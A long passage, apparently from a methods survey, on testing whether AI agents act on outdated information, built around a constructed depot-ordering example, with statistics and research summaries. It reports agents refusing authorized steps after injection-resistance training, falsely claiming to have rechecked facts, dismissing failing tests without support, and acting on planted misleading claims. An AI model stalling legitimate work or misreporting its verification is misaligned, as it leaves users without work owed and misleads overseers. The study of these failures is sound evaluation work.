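In a constructed example of 200 runs, the agent is careful in 100 and hasty in 100. It opens the record in 90% of the careful runs and 30% of the hasty ones. When it has read the record, it still orders from Leeds 10% of the time in careful runs and 60% of the time in hasty ones. Of the 120 runs in which the agent reads the record, 27 (22.5%) end in an order from Leeds. If the agent had read the record in all 200 runs, 70 (35%) would have ended that way.

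Comparisons between arms can go more badly wrong. Suppose a second arm is identical except that the search results label the record "updated". With the label, the agent opens the record in all 200 runs, but the label doesn't change what it does after reading. A tester who compares only the runs in which the agent read the record will find that it acted on old information in 22.5% of them without the label and 35% with it. The tester will wrongly conclude that the label makes agents more likely to act on old information, when the rate is higher only because the label brought more hasty runs into the comparison.

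Selecting cases by anything the treatment can affect can cause what statisticians call post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that this bias can go in any direction and be of any size. They found the practice, or closely related ones, in 35 of 75 experimental articles from three leading political science journals. Equal exclusion rates don't solve the problem, because two arms can lose the same number of subjects but different kinds of subject, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) explain in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*.

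Aronow and colleagues also show that exclusions are harmless if they depend on something that happens before the treatment. If two arms differ only in the text inside the shipping record, the agent decides whether to open it before the arms diverge. The tester can then compare just the runs in which the agent opened the record, although the result applies only to agents that open it. This doesn't work for an arm in which the agent never saw the figure of 42, because the missing figure may change what the agent looks for.

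One way to make sure the agent sees the update is forced exposure. The tester puts the update in an output the agent needs to finish the task, such as the record with the address, and confirms that the text reached the model. This measures how agents use an update they have received, but not whether they would have looked for it on their own.

The other remedy is to analyze every run by the condition the tester assigned it to, regardless of what the agent read. In the example, the agent never takes a reading in 80 of the 200 runs without the label. If 92% of those 80 end in an order from Leeds, as they might when the agent doesn't know about the change, they add about 74 orders to the 27 from the other runs, for a total of 101 out of 200. That is about 50%, compared with 35% with the label, so the label reduces orders from Leeds by about 15 percentage points. This estimate is correct, but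 it combines the agent's failure to look with its failure to use what it found.

To separate the two, a tester can force exposure in some runs and leave it up to the agent in others. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) used a similar design with search agents. It compared runs in which the agent chose its documents with runs in which documents were assigned at random, and also varied whether the agent decided when to stop.

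The tester also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for runs in which the change never happens. Kadu and colleagues replaced such runs in the clinic task and counted them as failures in the insurance task. Their main conditions differ only in what a later review screen shows, so the condition could not have affected whether the change happened. Replacing runs therefore shouldn't bias the comparison between conditions, though it limits the results to agents that get far enough to trigger the change.

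### The control arms

An order from Leeds after an unflagged update could have several causes, and each control arm removes or tests one of them.

| Arm | What the agent reads | Right depot | What the arm helps rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 42 at step 2, then a shipping record without the transfer | Leeds | The agent never used the stock reading |
| Snapshot | Only the current state, with 7 at Leeds | Hull | The agent can't do the task even without an old value |
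| Flagged update | The log line and a note that earlier stock figures are out of date | Hull | The agent ignores the transfer however clearly the text marks the change |
| Irrelevant change | A line of equal length about 35 units of another product | Leeds | Any extra log line alters the choice of depot |
| Retracted update | The log line and a later entry that cancels the transfer | Leeds | The agent avoids Leeds after any report of a transfer |

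The database must match the log in each arm. In the retracted arm, for example, a stock query should return 42 once the cancellation is in the log. The flagged arm has one more sentence than the others, so each of the others should include an unrelated sentence of the same length.

The irrelevant and retracted arms also detect over-updating. An agent that switches from Leeds to Hull whenever it sees a transfer would score perfectly on the unflagged update, but it would also switch needlessly when the transfer involved another product or had been cancelled.

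It is worth running simple scripts through all the arms before testing a model. Kadu and colleagues use some scripts that complete the task correctly and others with deliberate faults. A script that always orders from Hull should fail in the no-update arm. One that acts on every transfer entry and ignores cancellations should fail only in the retracted arm. If either script passes in every arm, the arms can't detect the fault built into it.

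### A result with 200 runs per arm

Suppose that an experiment with forced exposure gives the following constructed results in four of the arms.

| Arm | Orders from Leeds, out of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 184 | 92% |
| Unflagged update | 70 | 35% |
| Flagged update | 16 | 8% |
| Snapshot | 6 | 3% |

The excess stale rate is the rate after an unflagged update minus the rate in the snapshot arm, or $0.35 - 0.03 = 0.32$. The tester subtracts the snapshot rate because a few agents order from Leeds even when the only figure they have seen is 7. If the two arms are independent, the 95% interval is

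$$0.32 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{200} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.32 \pm 0.07,$$

or from about 25 to 39 percentage points.

Orders from Leeds fell from 184 in the no-update arm to 70 when the log line appeared, so the agent usually responded to the line, and it did so without a flag. If only 80 runs in the no-update arm had ended in an order from Leeds, the same 70 would have meant that the log line had almost no effect.

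Flagging lowers the rate from 35% to 8%, a difference of 27 points with an interval from about 19 to 35. Most of the excess disappears when the text marks the old figures as out of date. It's unclear from this why the agents failed without the flag. Some may not have connected the transfer with the stock, and others may have got the subtraction wrong. The flag may also prompt agents to query the stock again, so they don't have to do the subtraction. An extra arm in which the log reads "Leeds: 7" would show how much of the excess comes from having to work out the new figure.

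We also can't tell from the excess which of the 70 runs were persistence. Some may have been reasoned overrides, and telling the two apart requires evidence from the individual runs.

### What pairing changes

The interval above treats the arms as if they contained unrelated runs. The tester could instead create 200 scenarios, with different products, depots and quantities, and run each one once in every arm. The estimate would remain 32 points, but its uncertainty would now depend on the pairs that disagree. Let $n_{10}$ be the number of scenarios in which the agent uses the old depot only after the unflagged update, and $n_{01}$ the number in which it does so only in the snapshot arm. With $n$ scenarios, the standard error is

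$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_{10} + n_{01} - \frac{(n_{10} - n_{01})^2}{n}}.$$

If all six snapshot errors occur in scenarios where the agent also fails after the unflagged update, then $n_{10} = 64$ and $n_{01} = 0$, and the interval is 25.5 to 38.5 points. If none of them do, the counts are 70 and 6, and the interval is 24.7 to 39.3 points. Pairing has little effect on this interval because the snapshot arm has so few errors. For the effect of flagging, the interval is 19 to 35 points without pairing, and pairing could narrow it to about 21 to 33. Pairing also ensures that no arm gets easier scenarios by chance.

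Kadu and colleagues pair their runs in this way and use an exact sign test to check whether the disagreeing pairs split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In replayed runs, the tester may also be able to give both branches the same random draws. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this to reduce noise, while ensuring that each branch still follows its own correct distribution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp caution that models accessed through a company's servers may not allow such exact control.

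Treating repeated continuations of the same recording as independent runs can make a result look more certain than it is. If the 200 runs in each arm are 10 continuations from each of 20 recordings, the tester effectively has 20 scenarios. The tester should calculate the difference between the arms for each recording and analyze those 20 differences. If they average 32 points with a standard deviation of 25, the confidence interval runs from about 20 to 44 points, much wider than the 25 to 39 that the formula for independent runs would give.

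### What to vary

The basic experiment tests one update in one position. A tester can change six features to find out when persistence becomes more common.

The update may concern the same attribute as the old reading or another attribute that the reading depends on. At Leeds, for example, the stock may move, or a flood may close the loading bay. The tester can also vary the carrier of the update, which might be a log line, an email, an error message or a note from another agent. The wording should stay the same, and every carrier should appear with every scenario. Pakhomov and Nijkamp show why with data from ActBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Service responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of all tasks, so the first figure is not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to them.

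It is hard to vary the distance between the log line and the order without changing anything else. Moving the log line from step 7 to step 4 puts more text between it and the order, but also brings it closer to the stock reading. The tester can instead leave the log line where it is and add unrelated steps after it, as long as the control arms are made equally long.

Later text may also repeat the old value. An invoice that arrives after the transfer might mention 42 units at Leeds. The agent could reasonably take this for a new stock count, so the invoice should say that the figure dates from before the transfer. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving such a mention closer to the question without changing the messages or the number of mentions. They also varied the number of earlier updates and compared the results with those from equally long texts that had none. In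 the Leeds example, the stock might fall from 90 to 60 and then to 42 before the final transfer.

The downsides of a failed order and of a recheck affect both which choice is right and how careful the agent is. The instructions should state them, because an agent that doesn't know them may reasonably assume different stakes.

Testing every combination of features quickly becomes impractical. Six features with two settings each give 64 combinations, and testing each combination with six arms of 200 runs would require 76,800 runs. Most testers will have to start from a standard scenario and change one or two features at a time.

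### Threats to validity

An agent has reason to reject an implausible change. If the log records a transfer at 3 a.m. on a public holiday from a closed depot, the agent may be right to keep using the figure of 42 until someone confirms the transfer. Singh and colleagues had a language model rate how plausible each change would be in real use, and balanced their test sets by the ratings. Chao and colleagues had a model judge whether each message was believable by itself, in addition to the review by human experts.

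Unintended cues can make the test too easy. The only entry in a log stands out, as does a long sentence among terse records. Chao and colleagues reject pairs of messages with obvious cues and screen the surrounding conversation so that no other passage reveals the change. An agent with access to a file system might also find the evaluator's notes, so Kadu and colleagues run their agent under a separate account with restricted permissions and test whether it can reach the evaluation files.

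Cues can also distort the comparison between arms. In *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), researchers asked language models to play users and changed one condition in the prompt. This also changed answers that the condition should not have affected, apparently because the models inferred a different kind of person from it. Likewise, a note about outdated stock figures might suggest a badly run warehouse and make the agent more cautious about everything. The tester can check for this by recording a choice unrelated to the stock, such as the invoice format. If that choice also differs between arms, the note has done more than mark a figure as out of date.

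Finally, the old action may still be acceptable after the update. The transfer may be too small to matter, or the system may allow partial shipments or automatically send the rest from Hull. If the system rejects impossible orders immediately and without penalty, the agent can check the stock by placing the order. The tester has to rule out these possibilities in every generated scenario, because a template that works with one set of numbers can fail with another.

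## How to tell persistence from a reasoned override

To sort the 70 orders from Leeds in the constructed experiment into persistence and reasoned overrides, a tester has to read each run and determine what the agent had seen, how it responded, and whether any reason it gave is sound.

### Six questions about one run

The tester can ask these questions in order and stop at the first answer that settles the label.

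1. Did the agent form the old belief? The reading of 42 must have been in its context, and something the agent did must have depended on it, such as writing a plan that names Leeds. Otherwise the run isn't a test of persistence.
2. Was the update in the context when the agent decided? If the log line wasn't in the text sent to the model at step 8, the agent had no update to act on.
3. Did the update warrant a change? If an unchecked order was still reasonable after the log line, the agent was right to carry on.
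4. Does the action fit only the old value? An order for 30 units would also fit 77, the total an agent gets by misreading the direction of the transfer. The tester should look for a misreading or a faulty inference before blaming the old value.
5. Did the agent recheck? If it queried the stock again, the tester should judge the order by the result of that query.
6. Did the agent give a reason that the evidence supports? If so, the run is a reasoned override. If not, it is persistence.

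The tester should judge the run by what the agent could read at step 8, not by what came out later. Suppose an agent ignores the log line for no reason, but the order goes through because the warehouse had cancelled the transfer and not yet logged the cancellation. The run still counts as persistence, because the agent succeeded only by luck. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of language models that grade customer-support agents, applies the same principle by instructing the grader to count a right answer as a failure if the agent reached it the wrong way.

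Some runs will be hard to label, for example because the record of the agent's reasoning is missing. It is better to leave these unlabelled and report how many there are than to count them as persistence by default.

### Five versions of the Leeds run

| What the agent does after reading the log line | Label |
|---|---|
| Never mentions the transfer and orders from Leeds | Persistence, cause unknown |
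| Notes the transfer, then orders from Leeds anyway | Persistence |
| Queries the stock again, reads 7 and orders from Hull | Correct response to the update |
| Finds a later entry that cancels the transfer and orders from Leeds | Reasoned override |
| Suspects that an attacker planted the line and orders from Leeds | Depends on the grounds for suspicion and the cost of a recheck |

An agent that never mentions the transfer may have failed to connect it with the stock, or may have made the connection and left it out of its reasoning. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions about places while the world changes, includes a case in which an agent faced a mix of events and left something out. The researchers don't claim that distraction caused the omission. They also describe an agent acknowledging a change and then committing to an answer the change rules out. An agent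 that does this has at least shown that it registered the update.

The tester has to verify that the agent did recheck. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out criteria for judging evidence about agent runs that distinguish claimed verification from actual verification and attempted actions from successful ones. An agent that writes "Leeds stock confirmed" without sending a query after step 7 hasn't rechecked anything, and neither has one whose query timed out. The agent must also check the right fact, so finding out that the Leeds depot is open today doesn't count as rechecking its stock.

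An agent that rechecks the stock can still place the wrong order if the stock system updates only overnight. That isn't persistence unless the agent knew about the delay and so had reason to expect the same answer.

An agent that decides the transfer was cancelled has made a reasoned override only if the evidence supports that decision. Coding agents often dismiss a failing test by claiming that the failure is unrelated to their work or was there before they started. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, labels each such claim as supported by a test of the original code, unverified, or contradicted by the record of the run. The same labels fit the agent's decision at Leeds. A later cancellation entry would support it, a remark that transfers often fall through would leave it unverified, and an entry showing that Hull had received the 35 units would contradict it.

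The hardest case to label is an agent that rejects a new observation because it suspects a trick. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or a log. Developers train models to resist this. OpenAI, for instance, trains models to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources, and reports that this makes them more robust to instructions hidden in tool outputs. An agent trained this way might treat an unexpected log line as an attack.

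But the log line is only a record of a transfer, not an instruction. An agent can ignore instructions in a log and still use the log as evidence. Some training seems to make this distinction harder for models. *RAISED* (2026) found that models trained to resist injected instructions began harmless tasks but stopped before an authorized step that depended on guidance from a tool. The training had consistently discouraged the models from following planted instructions, but had given them much less practice in using legitimate information from the same source.

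Separate programs that screen tool outputs for attacks make similar mistakes. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often these detectors flag harmless outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the outputs in one set of agent tasks and 66.9% in another, although the flagged outputs contained no instructions. Horizon-Labs flagged less than 1% in both. If a detector removes the log line before the agent reads it, the agent never receives the update, so the run can't count as persistence.

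When the agent has read the line and distrusts it, the tester should look for specific grounds, such as the line being in a comment field that customers can edit or urging the agent to use a particular depot. A general distrust of logs isn't enough, especially as the figure of 42 also came from a tool. Even a well-founded suspicion rarely justifies ordering without a recheck, because with the costs used earlier, a recheck was worthwhile even before the line appeared. The order from Leeds is a reasoned override only if the suspicion has specific support and a recheck would have cost more than it was worth.

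### What the action can show

The order is the strongest evidence because it causes the harm and can be checked without relying on the agent's own account. But different beliefs can lead to the same order. An agent might choose Hull because the customer lives nearby, while still assuming that Leeds holds 42. A test that scored only the choice of depot would miss this stale belief, which might lead to a mistake on the next order.

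A tester can infer more about an agent's beliefs when the agent makes many choices. Akke and colleagues studied models that chose batches of experiments. They estimated each model's beliefs from its written reasoning and again from the experiments it proposed, and the two estimates agreed well. A shipping agent that places one order provides much less evidence, so in most tests the tester will also need to question the agent directly or read its reasoning.

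### Asking the agent without changing the run

Asking an agent about the stock can change what it does next. Wang and colleagues found that agents did better in most settings when they had to state their beliefs before acting. The question could therefore prevent the failure the tester is trying to observe.

The tester can avoid this by branching the run, which means asking the question in a copy of the context and then discarding the copy. It is best to ask twice, once before step 7 and once just before the order, to find out whether the log line changed the answer. Each question needs its own copy so that earlier questions can't influence later answers.

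*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) used a strict form of this method in conversations where one model tries to persuade another. At each turn, the researchers copied the context of the model being persuaded, added a yes-or-no question, and let the model produce a single token, which is a word or part of a word. They recorded the probability of each answer and calculated

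$$s_{t,k} = p^{\text{yes}}_{t,k} - p^{\text{no}}_{t,k}$$

for question $k$ at turn $t$. The score runs from −1 for a certain no to +1 for a certain yes, and they averaged it over several questions. Limiting the answer to one token also means that the model can't write out a chain of reasoning and update its belief on the way to the answer.

At Leeds, the question might be whether the depot holds at least 30 units. The answer and the order together narrow down what went wrong.

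| Answer in the copy | Order in the original run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leeds | The agent hasn't taken in the change |
| No | Leeds | The agent can work out the change when asked, but didn't use it |
| No | Hull | The agent used the update |
| Yes | Hull | The agent chose Hull for some other reason |

Asking a question in a separate branch keeps it from affecting the original run, but the question can still influence the answer. A question about the stock at Leeds directs the model to the fact it may have neglected, so a correct answer shows only that the model could work out the change when prompted. The wording also matters. *Ask WhAI* (2025) questioned simulated doctors outside their main conversation and found that changing only the format of the questions altered when a belief first appeared in the answers.

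A model's correct answer about its surroundings doesn't show that it had a good reason to act against that answer. In three examples from *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a model navigating a grid correctly reported that a wall or locked door blocked its chosen direction, but still moved that way. The researchers asked for the report in a separate pass, so the model couldn't see its answer when it chose the move.

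*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to test whether the answers capture what the agent is acting on. Let $\theta$ be the true state, $a$ the action and $P_E$ the probability the model reports. If the report contains everything the agent knows about the state, then

$$a \perp \theta \mid P_E.$$

Once the tester knows what the agent reported, the agent's action should give no further information about the true state. Suppose that in many runs, some with real transfers and some with cancelled ones, agents report an 80% chance that Leeds can fill the order. If Leeds is empty more often when these agents choose Hull than when they choose Leeds, their choices draw on information that their reports leave out. The researchers check for this by testing whether a statistical model predicts the true state better from the report and action together than from the report alone.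 The method needs many runs, so a tester can use it to decide whether to trust the questions in general, but not to settle the label of a single run.

### What written reasoning can leave out

Most of the labels above depend on the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, which is often incomplete. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts that in 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, models given hints to the answers acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. An agent could likewise rely on the figure of 42, or on the log line, without mentioning it.

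The reasoning may also come after the choice. *The belief-action gap* stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and forced it to pick a move. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model also stated its choice in words, its preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) detected a model's decisions to use a tool from its internal activity, before the model had written any reasoning. If an agent settles on Leeds early and mentions a cancelled transfer near the end, the cancellation may be a justification for the choice rather than its cause.

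Still, the written reasoning can affect what an agent does, though it may not record everything that influenced the action. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gave agents a record in which a file was either locked or unlocked, and replaced their reasoning with reasoning written for the other version. When the file was locked but the reasoning treated it as unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs of records, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. In a variant where a file's status changed partway through, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the outdated status if it had to act without reasoning. It moved the now-locked file in 17 pairs and the now-unlocked file in only 4.

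*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports an earlier failure. Its agents generally carried out the decisions they had stated, but drew wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. In the Leeds run, such an agent would write down the transfer, conclude that Leeds can still supply 30 units, and order them. A tester should check both that the conclusion follows from the reasoning and that the order follows from the conclusion.

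The same uncertainty applies to reasoned overrides. If an agent cites a cancellation entry that is in the log, the tester can confirm that the entry supports the agent's stated reason, but not that the agent relied on the entry when it acted. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), which studied how agents investigate before taking consequential actions, makes the same distinction.

A tester can learn more by replaying the run without the cancellation entry. If the agent still orders from Leeds in most continuations, the entry probably didn't cause the original order. In similar experiments, *From Evidence to Action* found that agents may still act when researchers withhold the decisive evidence. The original run would still count as a reasoned override by the operational definition, because the agent had a supported reason. But the same agent might well persist in a stale belief when it has no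 such reason.

### What happened when researchers labelled real failures

Fan and colleagues have made the most complete attempt to apply such labels to existing benchmarks. They count a failure as state drift only after ruling out the simpler explanations listed earlier. A language model does most of the labelling, then makes another pass in which it tries to assign each case of drift to a different category. That pass removed 32% to 47% of the candidates, depending on the benchmark.

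The paper's clearest result comes from LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. The test used a version that supplies all the relevant conversations, so missing evidence can't explain a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Two judge models from different families both labelled 16 of these failures as drift. That is 44.4% of the failures (95% interval 30% to 60%), but only about 5% of all the questions. In the other 20 failures, the model answered when it should have declined (10), gave the answer in the wrong form (9), or reasoned badly (1).

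On other benchmarks, the share of failures attributed to drift varied widely. In MemoryArena, where tasks span several sessions, drift accounted for 63.5% of shopping failures, 38.5% of search failures and 19.0% of travel failures. The other travel failures were mainly answers that didn't address the task. On part of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, drift accounted for 10 of 16 failures.

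These figures depend heavily on who does the labelling. On LongMemEval, a DeepSeek judge found drift in 23 of the 36 failures and GPT-4o found it in 20. They agreed on 16 cases of drift and 9 cases of something else, or 69.4% of the total. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.694 - 0.515}{1 - 0.515} \approx 0.37,$$

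where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two judges who used the labels equally often but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Fan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 between two passes by the same DeepSeek judge. This is puzzling because they also report that the passes agreed on 77.8% of cases, which would allow a kappa of at most about 0.58 with two possible labels. Perhaps the 0.67 refers to the full set of categories. Agreement across model families is more informative, because a judge that agrees with itself may be repeating its own mistakes.

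A cautious count includes only the cases that both judges labelled as drift, which gives 16. Counting every case that either judge labelled as drift gives 27, or 75% of the failures. A tester who used only one judge could have reported 56% or 64%, with no sign that the figure was in doubt.

Two people also labelled 12 cases, chosen to include many that the judges had disputed. The model judge had found drift in six of them, one person found it in one, and the other found it in three. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the judge's rates as upper limits. For another six cases, the people described the failure in their own words before seeing the categories, and every description fitted one of the categories. This suggests that the categories are sensible, although the people and the judge often disagreed about which category a case belonged to.

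The number is probably even lower for persistence, because drift can occur when nothing has been superseded. In one of the 16 confirmed cases, a user has a 20-gallon fish tank, a 5-gallon tank and a 1-gallon tank for a friend's child, which the user mentions only once. When asked how many tanks there are, including the child's, the model answers two. The model overlooked a tank rather than relying on outdated information, since none of the tanks had been removed. Questions about changed information, which come closer to testing persistence, produced 8 of the 36 failures, and the judges confirmed drift in only 2 of them.

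The judges also failed to agree on why an agent had used the wrong fact, with a kappa close to zero on every benchmark. Reading records afterwards may show that an agent used the wrong fact, but it doesn't reliably show why.

### Building the mistake into the test

Fan and colleagues responded by creating StateMemBench, a benchmark where the mechanism is known in advance. A program generates a sequence of events, such as a rule, a change to an amount and a cancellation. It replays them to calculate the right answer, and a language model turns them into a conversation. They also wrote simulated readers that each make one kind of mistake. One uses whatever it read most recently, another uses the value mentioned most often, and another repeats a total without recalculating it. An event sequence counts as a trap if at least one of these readers gets the wrong answer.

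In one scenario, a shopper buys 10 snack packs a week and works out that two weeks will take 20. The weekly amount later falls to 7, and the shopper asks how many packs to order for two weeks. The right answer is 14, but a reader that doesn't recalculate answers 20. If the system under test also answers 20, the tester has good evidence that it failed to recalculate and doesn't have to guess from its reasoning.

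In the basic Leeds scenario, a reader that trusts the latest number would answer 35, the last figure in the log. A reader that never recalculates and one that trusts the first figure it sees would both answer 42, so the scenario can't distinguish them. An extra step would separate them, for example if the stock system reported 60 and then 42 before the transfer.

Each question has a fixed pool of three or four plausible answers, which the agent being tested doesn't see. The pool contains the right answer, the answer an agent would give if it relied on the outdated information, and one or two neutral alternatives. A grader matches the agent's reply to the pool, so that outdated answers are counted separately from other errors.

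The share of outdated answers can be misleading on its own. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a memory program called LightMem gave the outdated answer to 14.9% of the 322 questions, compared with 64.0% when the model read the whole conversation. But LightMem's share was low because it usually failed to produce any recognizable answer. It gave a plausible answer to only 52 questions, and 48 of those answers were outdated.

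Fan and colleagues also include "anti-trap" cases, in which the old answer remains correct. A later message might mention another value but lack the authority to change anything, so a system that always prefers the latest message gets the answer wrong. Most systems scored close to the maximum on these cases, but the scores can't show whether systems in ordinary use more often abandon a belief too soon or keep it too long, because the researchers used a weak model to select the cases. They kept an anti-trap case only if that model usually answered it correctly, and kept the other cases only if it usually fell into the trap.

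### Counting the opposite error

The irrelevant and retracted control arms identify agents that drop old beliefs too readily. An agent can also over-update on unreliable evidence, and it may resist one kind of evidence but not another.

In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated a patient's risk as new information arrived. Across 4,545 steps, neutral information never changed the estimates, and repeated information left them unchanged in about 97% of steps. Models may handle weak but relevant evidence less well. In *BayesBench* (2026), larger models were sometimes overconfident in a task about coins, making more extreme predictions than the evidence supported.

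Plausible but wrong claims can be much more damaging. *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence* (Sheng, Wang and Zhou, 2026) introduces EnvTrustBench, a benchmark that places such claims in an agent's environment. In one example, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report through the current address, but a message falsely claims that this address is out of use and recommends another. Every case has a correct action, a wrong action that the misleading claim supports, and some way for the agent to find out which is right. The benchmark checks the agent's final action and uses the record of the run to determine whether the misleading claim led to it.

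They tested 14 combinations of a model and an agent program on 55 cases, five times each. The agents took the wrong action in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 96.4%. The results also varied greatly between scenarios. When the task was to choose a login component, Codex took the wrong action in 8% of runs with Qwen3.6-Plus and in all of them with GPT-5.5.

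The best combination always took the right action in a scenario about whether to apply a database change. In one case that Sheng and colleagues examined closely, a downloaded script contained a claim that the change could go ahead, and running the script would have overwritten the agent's decision. The agent read the script without running it, checked the current approval records and recorded the correct decision. A good shipping agent would likewise treat the log line as a reason to query the stock instead of relying on the line alone.

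The 83.3% comes from cases the researchers describe as stress tests, so it doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong at work. They used the results of each round to design the next, which may have made the later cases more misleading. The figure also mixes over-updating with other errors. Some of the misleading claims are false reports of a recent change, but others are old guidance, such as a note that billing still relies on an archived ledger. An agent may also read the misleading claim before it has formed any correct belief to abandon. In all these cases, the agent acts on a single claim without comparing it with the other available evidence, as often happens in persistence too.

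A tester should therefore report two error rates, one for runs in which the old value is wrong and one for runs in which it is still right. Suppose an agent persists in 35% of runs with a real transfer and switches needlessly in 5% of runs with a cancelled one. After its developers tell it to trust the latest message, the rates become 5% and 40%. Let $\pi$ be the share of logged transfers that are real. The new instruction reduces the total number of errors only if

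$$0.05\pi + 0.40(1-\pi) < 0.35\pi + 0.05(1-\pi),$$

that is, if $\pi$ is above about 0.54. The two errors needn't cost the same, however. With the earlier figures, ordering from Leeds when the stock has gone costs 90 more than ordering from Hull, while a needless switch to Hull costs only 10. The instruction then pays for itself if more than about 11% of logged transfers are real.

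## How language models handle values overwritten in their context

The simplest test of how a language model handles changing values doesn't involve an agent. A researcher writes a text in which a variable takes several values in turn, then asks the model for the current one. For example, the researcher might write that the Leeds depot holds 90 units, then 60, then 42, then 7, and ask how many it holds now.

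This task is easier than the shipping task because the text states every new value, so the model doesn't have to work out what a transfer does to the stock. The question also directs the model to the right variable, whereas nobody asks the shipping agent about Leeds before it places the order. A model could therefore pass this test and still order from an empty depot, though failing it would show a basic weakness.

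### When the text contradicts training

Researchers first studied conflicts between a text and what a model had learned in training. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a text claiming that the capital of France is London. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies such conflicts in code generation, defines them using a model $\mathcal{M}$ and a question $q$. The answer $\mathcal{M}(q)$, given without any background text, is the model's parametric knowledge, so called because training stores it in the model's parameters. A conflict exists when a context $c'$ contradicts that answer. The researchers then check whether $\mathcal{M}(c', q)$, the answer given with that context, matches the model's original answer, the one in the context or neither.

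Early results seemed to disagree about whether models follow text that contradicts their own answers. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct answers in a set of passages with wrong ones, and seven models ignored the passages about 47% of the time. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that models followed a conflicting document when it was the only one they saw, but resisted it if they had first seen evidence for their own answer.

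*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tries to reconcile these results by sorting the experiments according to what the model sees and what the task requires. A model should follow the document when the question is about the document, and its training when the question is about what it knows. How often a fact appeared in training also matters. Researchers therefore no longer expect models to favor one source in general, and instead try to predict which source a model will follow under given conditions.

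These findings don't carry over directly to superseded beliefs. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between the text and the model's trained knowledge, conflicts between two parts of the text, and inconsistencies within the trained knowledge. The Leeds case is closest to the second kind, because the depot is invented and the model can't have learned its stock in training. But the two readings don't contradict each other, since each was true when the agent took it. The model has to work out which reading is more recent, not which source to trust.

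### Hundreds of values under one name

In psychology, proactive interference means that earlier learning disrupts the recall of later learning. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts the standard human experiment into PI-LLM, a test for language models. The model reads a stream of key-value pairs, in which each key is a category and each value is a word that belongs to it. In a small example, "visual art" takes the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and finally seascape, while the values of "tools" and "landform" also change in between. After reading the stream, the model must give the last value of every key.

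The full test has 46 keys, each given between 3 and 400 values. The keys appear in random order, except that no key appears twice in a row. The answer is always the key's last value, so finding it takes little searching.

Accuracy $A$ fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of values per key, $n$:

$$A(n) \approx \alpha - \beta \log_{10} n.$$

Every tenfold increase in $n$ therefore lowers accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. A model that scored 100% with 4 values per key and 50% with 40 would reach zero at 400. Each early overwrite lowers accuracy more than each later one. Medium-sized models started at 100%, but with 400 values per key all except one fell to 0%. The largest models stayed relatively accurate. Among the open models, a model's size predicted how well it resisted interference, but its maximum input length did not.

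Accuracy declined differently when Wang and Sun presented the updates in a strict sequence instead of shuffling them. It stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero.

More values also make the text longer, which could itself cause errors. To check this, Wang and Sun kept the stream at 46 keys with a fixed number of values each and varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to track two keys, but right less than 5% of the time with all 46. Length alone can't explain that drop, but neither can the number of old values per key, which was also fixed. The control therefore shows the effect of tracking many keys at once more than the effect of overwriting. This also suggests that the steep decline in the main experiment overstates the risk to an agent that needs only one figure,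 such as the stock at Leeds.

Wang and Sun inserted an instruction late in the stream to disregard all earlier values of a key, but this raised accuracy at 100 values per key by less than 10 points. The wrong answers then clustered around the values just before the instruction. They got better results by inserting a fake exchange with a question about the current values, a made-up reply and a request to start tracking afresh. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values per key as it had with 30 to 45 without it.

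Reasoning before answering did not help in three of the four pairs of models that Wang and Sun compared. However, they finished their experiments in May 2025, and the reasoning versions ran out of room for their output when the test went beyond about 100 values per key.

### First values or recent ones

If a model gives an old value, it matters which one. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used streams much like Wang and Sun's but asked for either the first or the latest value of a category. Both conditions used the same stream, so any difference in results must come from the question. Thirty-nine models completed the test at every level, from 3 to 300 values per category.

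All 39 models recalled the first value in a category more accurately than the latest one. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value stayed nearly perfect up to 50 values per category and was still about 25% at 300. People usually show the reverse pattern in comparable experiments, because new learning disrupts old memories more than old memories disrupt new learning.

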